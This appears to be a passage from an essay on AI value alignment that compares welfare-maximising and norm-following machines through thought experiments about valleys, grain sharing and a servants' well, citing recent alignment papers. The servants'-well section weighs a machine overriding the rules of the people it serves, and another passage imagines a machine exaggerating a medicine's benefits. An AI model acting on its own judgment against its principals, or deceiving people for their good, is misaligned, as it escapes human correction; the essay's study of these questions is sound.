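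Someone who wants the agent to respect norms can reply that keeping a norm may be part of people's welfare. If each of the four gains 2 from living among people who comply, and the designer left this out, the correct welfare figures are 11 with compliance and 10 without. Everyone is then better off with the norm, so it needs no bonus to justify it. This reply is consistent with the theorem and corrects only the welfare figures. It can justify the norm for an Awá man whose life goes better because his arrows have the proper feathers, but it can't justify a norm that nobody would be worse off without.

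Another reply is to reject the Pareto principle. A person who thinks that promises matter in themselves may deny that a world is better because four promise-breakers are slightly happier in it. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity doesn't support this reply, because the preferences in the theorem are over complete descriptions of what happens, so none of them rests on a mistaken forecast. Anyone who rejects the principle must therefore hold that an outcome can be better even though it is worse for everyone. Many people who believe that punishment should fit the crime are committed to this view without realizing it.

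In 2003, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang also objected that the theorem restricts how one society ranks its options but not how the rankings of different societies relate. A learner could use a simple sum in the lower valley and give priority to the worse off in the upper valley, merely because the valleys have different traditions, and still respect every unanimous preference in each. Kaplow and Shavell agreed in their 2004 reply. They said that ruling out such differences requires further assumptions, which they find compelling but which their original argument did not need. So someone can accept the theorem and still think that each society should have its own welfare function.

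### Rules that stand in for something else

The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to keep both norms and welfare by assigning them to different levels of thinking. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple rules that they have learned to feel strongly about. At the *critical* level, they work out which rules would do the most good if people held them, and what to do when two rules conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias, who could think critically all the time. Human beings can't, so they should mostly keep to the rules and think critically when they have time and no personal stake in the answer.

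A machine may resemble Hare's archangel in speed and still be maximising the wrong thing. If it is, it needs the rules as much as a hurried person does. Two-level utilitarianism therefore gives the machine a reason to obey norms that its own calculations reject, but doesn't specify exactly how sure the machine must be before it stops obeying them.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure but a different ideal. It starts from *contractualism*, the view that people who value different things should do what they would agree to under fair conditions. The agreement must leave everyone better off than their best alternative would, and nobody may deceive, manipulate or coerce the others. Nobody can negotiate every decision, so a machine should use substitutes that take fewer resources. It can simulate the negotiation,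 ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or apply a rule that stores the result of past agreements. Rules take the fewest resources and are the least accurate.

In one version of the proposal, the machine picks the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

Suppose two households need water from one channel. The valley's rule is to alternate days, which gives each household a gain of 4 compared with fighting over the water. A simulated negotiation would find a split with gains of 6 and 3. Each option's score is the product of the two gains, minus 1 for applying the rule or 5 for running the simulation. The rule scores 16 − 1 = 15 and the simulation scores 18 − 5 = 13, so the rule is better. One year a crop ripens early, and the rule gives gains of only 1 and 4, while a simulated bargain gives 5 and 4. The simulation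 is then better, scoring 20 − 5 = 15 against 4 − 1 = 3 for the rule.

The formula requires us to compare the two households' scales, which multiplying gains alone did not require. If we measure the first household's gains in units a quarter of the size, its 4 becomes 16 and its 6 becomes 24. In the ordinary year the simulation then scores higher, 67 to 63, although nothing about the households has changed. A machine that weighs people's gains against the computation it uses therefore has to decide how much those gains are worth.

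Levine and colleagues suggest that utilitarians could use the same method with total welfare as the ideal, which would bring it close to Hare's theory. Unlike total welfare, which can rise while one household loses everything, the contractual ideal requires each party to gain.

### Living together without a common goal

Both of these theories treat norms as approximations to an ideal answer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that societies have a deep common objective that would dissolve their disagreements if people discovered it. They think a society holds together because it has ways of settling conflicts between people who want different things. One of these ways is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which depends on context, is often arbitrary, changes over time, and rests on approval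 and disapproval.

On this account, the machine in the upper valley should learn how people there expect a grain carrier to behave, just as a chatbot should learn that a joke suitable for a comedy writer may not suit a customer-service desk. It doesn't need to look for a welfare function behind the norms, and Leibo and colleagues suspect that looking for one would end with one group imposing its values on others. They also think language models have made part of the old problem easier. Researchers used to worry that a cleaning robot would throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers, but a language model can already infer that somebody probably owns the phone.

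The theory explains how people with different goals can live side by side, but it explains less well when they should abandon a particular norm. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the same processes can stabilise bad behaviour, and calling that behaviour bad requires a standard other than appropriateness.

Gabriel looks for that standard in fair procedures. The farmer's moral parliament could settle what she should do, but she would still have to persuade neighbours who weighed the moral theories differently. He therefore asks which principles people could accept for AI while still disagreeing about morality. They might support the same principle for different reasons, as people of different religions support human rights. They might also ask what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks people in that position would probably want safe systems,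 some human control and perhaps limits on how much inequality AI could create.

He would let a society's own principles of justice guide the machines it uses. But where a practice oppresses people or endangers their lives, he thinks designers may have to build in limits, even if the practice has wide support. Human rights are a natural source of such limits. Rights against being harmed have broad support but provide little guidance on what a machine should aim for. Rights to food or education would provide more guidance but have less support. He cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that repeatedly found the same few principles but substantial disagreement about what they meant, much as Duncker would have expected.

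### A fixed floor or a local choice

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how firm such limits should be. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that fitting AI to people's actual preferences is the wrong goal, because values with strong local support can ruin the societies that hold them. They propose a minimum standard that no community may lower. A system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's real problem, and must do so accurately, honestly and lawfully. Above that minimum, it may adapt to local language, custom and many legitimate trade-offs between values.

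Kazeev and Phan's example of a norm below the floor is bribery. Where officials expect bribes, a machine that adapted fully to local practice would help people arrange them, and so help keep the practice going. The floor also limits a machine designed only to maximise welfare. If patients take their medicine more reliably when they have too much faith in it, such a machine might learn to exaggerate the medicine's benefits. Kazeev and Phan forbid this however much good it does, because they treat honesty as a limit on what the machine may do and don't trade it off against other goods.

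Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, but worry about who defines flourishing. A system with a hidden idea of the good life could push everyone towards it under the guise of kindness. They would let individuals and communities choose the goals, with many centres of oversight instead of one. Someone might, for example, ask a system to hold them to their long-term plans. The researchers think such guidance differs from guidance imposed by a company or an expert because people are free to choose it.

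The two papers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Laukkonen and colleagues require systems to be safe and reject the idea that any preference is as good as another, while Kazeev and Phan leave plenty of room for local choice. They disagree about communities that knowingly choose something below the floor. The case for a floor is stronger than the case for local choice when the choice harms people who had no part in making it, but weaker when the people harmed are the ones who chose. But the floor is an oddly narrow way to protect people's welfare, because it covers lies and bribes and leaves other harms to law and ordinary safety limits.

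In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. This is a reason to be careful with the phrase "local values", because a system said to adapt to a community's values may only be learning which of two answers people there tend to pick.

### When the norms move

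Norms may also change while people are using the machine, partly because they are using it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who each have a personal assistant. A person's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, but the assistant pulls them back towards its record of the person's past values. It updates that record as the person's values change.

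This example of the pull uses invented numbers and leaves out random changes and the influence of friends. Suppose values are points on a line from −1 to 1, and the most suitable point moves by 0.01 at each step. A person who closes a tenth of the gap between their values and that point at each step ends up 0.1 behind it. If, at each step, an assistant also pulls the person a fifth of the way towards its record and moves the record 5% of the way towards their present values, the person ends up 0.5 behind. If the assistant moves its record halfway at each step instead, they end up only 0.14 behind.

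People may not notice the problem. In the model, they keep using an assistant as long as its record is close to their own values, and the slow assistant is only 0.2 behind the person, even though both are far behind events. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt more readily, but they have tested this only in a model that defines the best values as those that suit present conditions. In a slaveholding society, those might be the values of a contented slaveholder, and they also note that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

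A machine with a correct welfare objective would avoid this lag, since it could change its advice with the weather without needing new values.

### A ribbon on the arm

Suppose everyone who enters a barn in the upper valley ties a grey ribbon round one arm, though this has no effect on the grain. A norm-following machine would wear one. A welfare-maximising machine would too if the owner were watching and would be offended otherwise, and nearly every other position also supports wearing it. For Levine and colleagues, the ribbon is a stored rule that takes almost no effort to apply. Leibo and colleagues would expect many perfectly good norms to be this arbitrary. Kazeev and Phan would class it as a local convention above the floor, and Gabriel's limits on harmful practices would not rule it out.

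The positions differ when the machine works alone at night. A welfare-maximising machine leaves the ribbon off to save ten seconds, unless its objective includes the owner's wish that everyone wear one even when nobody can see it. A norm-following machine puts it on. Hare would probably want the machine to do the same, since skipping the ribbon at night makes the habit harder to keep during the day. If silly rules help people judge whether their neighbours will enforce the important ones, a machine that skipped them might also cause some harm that its welfare score didn't count.

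Mistakes in this case do little harm. A machine that gave the custom too little weight would annoy people until somebody corrected it, and one that gave it too much might let the grain get wet while it searched for a ribbon. Even a machine that follows norms therefore needs some idea of when people would excuse breaking them.

### Sharing after the hail stops

Now suppose nets protect the whole upper valley from hail. Each of fifty households still carries ten sacks to its neighbours every autumn and loses one to damp and mice on the way. Together they waste fifty sacks a year on insurance they no longer need.

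The norm-following machine keeps carrying the grain. The welfare-maximising machine's objective favours stopping, but if it stops without warning, a family that was counting on its ten sacks goes short, so it should first tell people how much grain the custom loses. A follower of Hare would carry the grain this autumn and raise the question after the harvest. Levine and colleagues would treat the rule as the record of an agreement the households would no longer make, and a loss of fifty sacks a year would justify the effort of negotiating a new one.

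A machine that had learned only that people rank sharing above not sharing could not detect that the reason for sharing had gone. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of utility functions and preference orderings in general in *Full-Stack Alignment*. An ordering records what people prefer but not why, so it can't represent that someone values honesty because it creates trust. They want models that keep values and norms together with the reasons for them. With such a model, the machine could tell the valley that the rule existed because of hail and that the hail has stopped. Kazeev and Phan's machine must also be accurate, so it has to report that the nets work, even to people who would rather not hear it, while leaving the valley to decide what to do.

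The learned objective could be wrong about this case in ways that are hard to see. Carrying grain may have become the main reason neighbours visit one another. Or the nets may fail in a once-in-forty-years storm, and a valley that had given up sharing could not restore the habit in a week. People can count the fifty sacks the valley loses each year by following the old norm, but the harm from ending it might not appear for decades and could then be great.

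### The servants' well

In a third valley, servants are not allowed to draw water from the main well in dry months. Their children walk two hours to a muddy spring and are often ill. A servant who complains loses their job. The machine manages the well, and a servant's child asks it for water.

The two approaches disagree seriously in this case. A machine that follows local norms refuses the child water, and observing what people punish only strengthens its confidence in the rule. The theory of appropriateness can explain how the rule survives, but doesn't by itself provide grounds for condemning it. A welfare-maximising machine gives the child water, provided its objective counts the servants' welfare. If it learned that objective from the masters' conduct alone, it may also refuse. The Pareto principle doesn't settle the matter, because the masters like having the well to themselves and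 would be worse off if the rule changed.

Contractualists would ask what the servants would accept if they were free to refuse. The answer depends on where the bargaining starts. If the machine measures gains from the present arrangement, in which the masters control the water, it may arrive at a "fair" agreement that gives the servants one bucket a week. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, so the machine would first have to classify control of the well as coercion. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad enough values can use a fair procedure to endorse them. Yet their own floor gives the child little direct help if the rule is a law that the masters apply to every servant alike. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law by how predictably and impartially rules apply, and treat unjust laws as a separate problem. Gabriel is clearest, because he allows limits on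 harmful practices however popular they are. Laukkonen and colleagues defend a community's right to choose its own goals, but that right is least convincing where some members can't take part in choosing.

A machine that overrides every norm its objective classifies as harmful to the weak could end up harming them. On Yasawa, a taboo keeps pregnant women from eating some nourishing fish. A machine that had plenty of information about nutrition but none about ciguatera would classify the taboo as a norm that harms people who can't object. If it persuaded the women to eat barracuda, it would poison some of them.

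With the well, unlike the fish, the machine can check the harm in several ways. The children are visibly ill, the servants would complain in private, and the people who enforce the rule are exempt from it. Giving one child a drink would also do little damage if the machine has misunderstood. Breaking down the wall round the well is riskier, and the masters might take revenge on the servants. Before going that far, the machine could refuse to turn children away, report what it has seen to someone with authority over the masters, and leave the larger change to people. If its objective is right, this caution leaves the children at the spring for more months, which is a serious harm.

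### A valley that can't agree

Finally, suppose half the people in the upper valley have come to think that lending grain at interest is acceptable, while the other half think it shameful. A farmer asks the machine to draw up a loan. The norm-following machine has no settled norm to follow, but the welfare-maximising machine can still answer because its objective ranks lending against not lending. If it keeps everybody's accounts, its answer becomes the valley's practice before the people there have settled the question. A machine that maximised expected choiceworthiness would have the same effect, though its calculation would be more modest.

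Most of the other positions leave the question to people. Hadfield would look for the institution that settles such disputes, such as a council of elders. Levine and colleagues recommend real negotiation when a case is new, involves many parties and needs a definite agreement. Gabriel would want a procedure that each half could accept even if it lost. They differ on what should happen in the meantime. Laukkonen and colleagues lean towards letting each user choose, which works well for a diet but less well for a loan, because opponents may object to lending's effect on the whole valley. Kazeev and Phan would consider either choice between such goals legitimate, and would insist only that the machine state the borrower's risks truthfully and break no law.

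Giving each household an assistant that shares its opinion could make the dispute harder to end. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a slow assistant draws its user back towards old views, so both lenders and their critics would be less likely to change their minds.

Waiting could also harm the borrower, who needs seed before planting. The machine could offer a loan without interest from the common store, if there is one, or draw up a loan for one season that either side could cancel without penalty. Either would let the borrower plant and leave the valley free to decide against lending next year. A welfare-maximising machine would have reason to keep that choice open only if it allowed that its objective might be wrong. The way people argue about the loan, and what happens to the borrower, would then give it evidence about welfare that it doesn't yet have.
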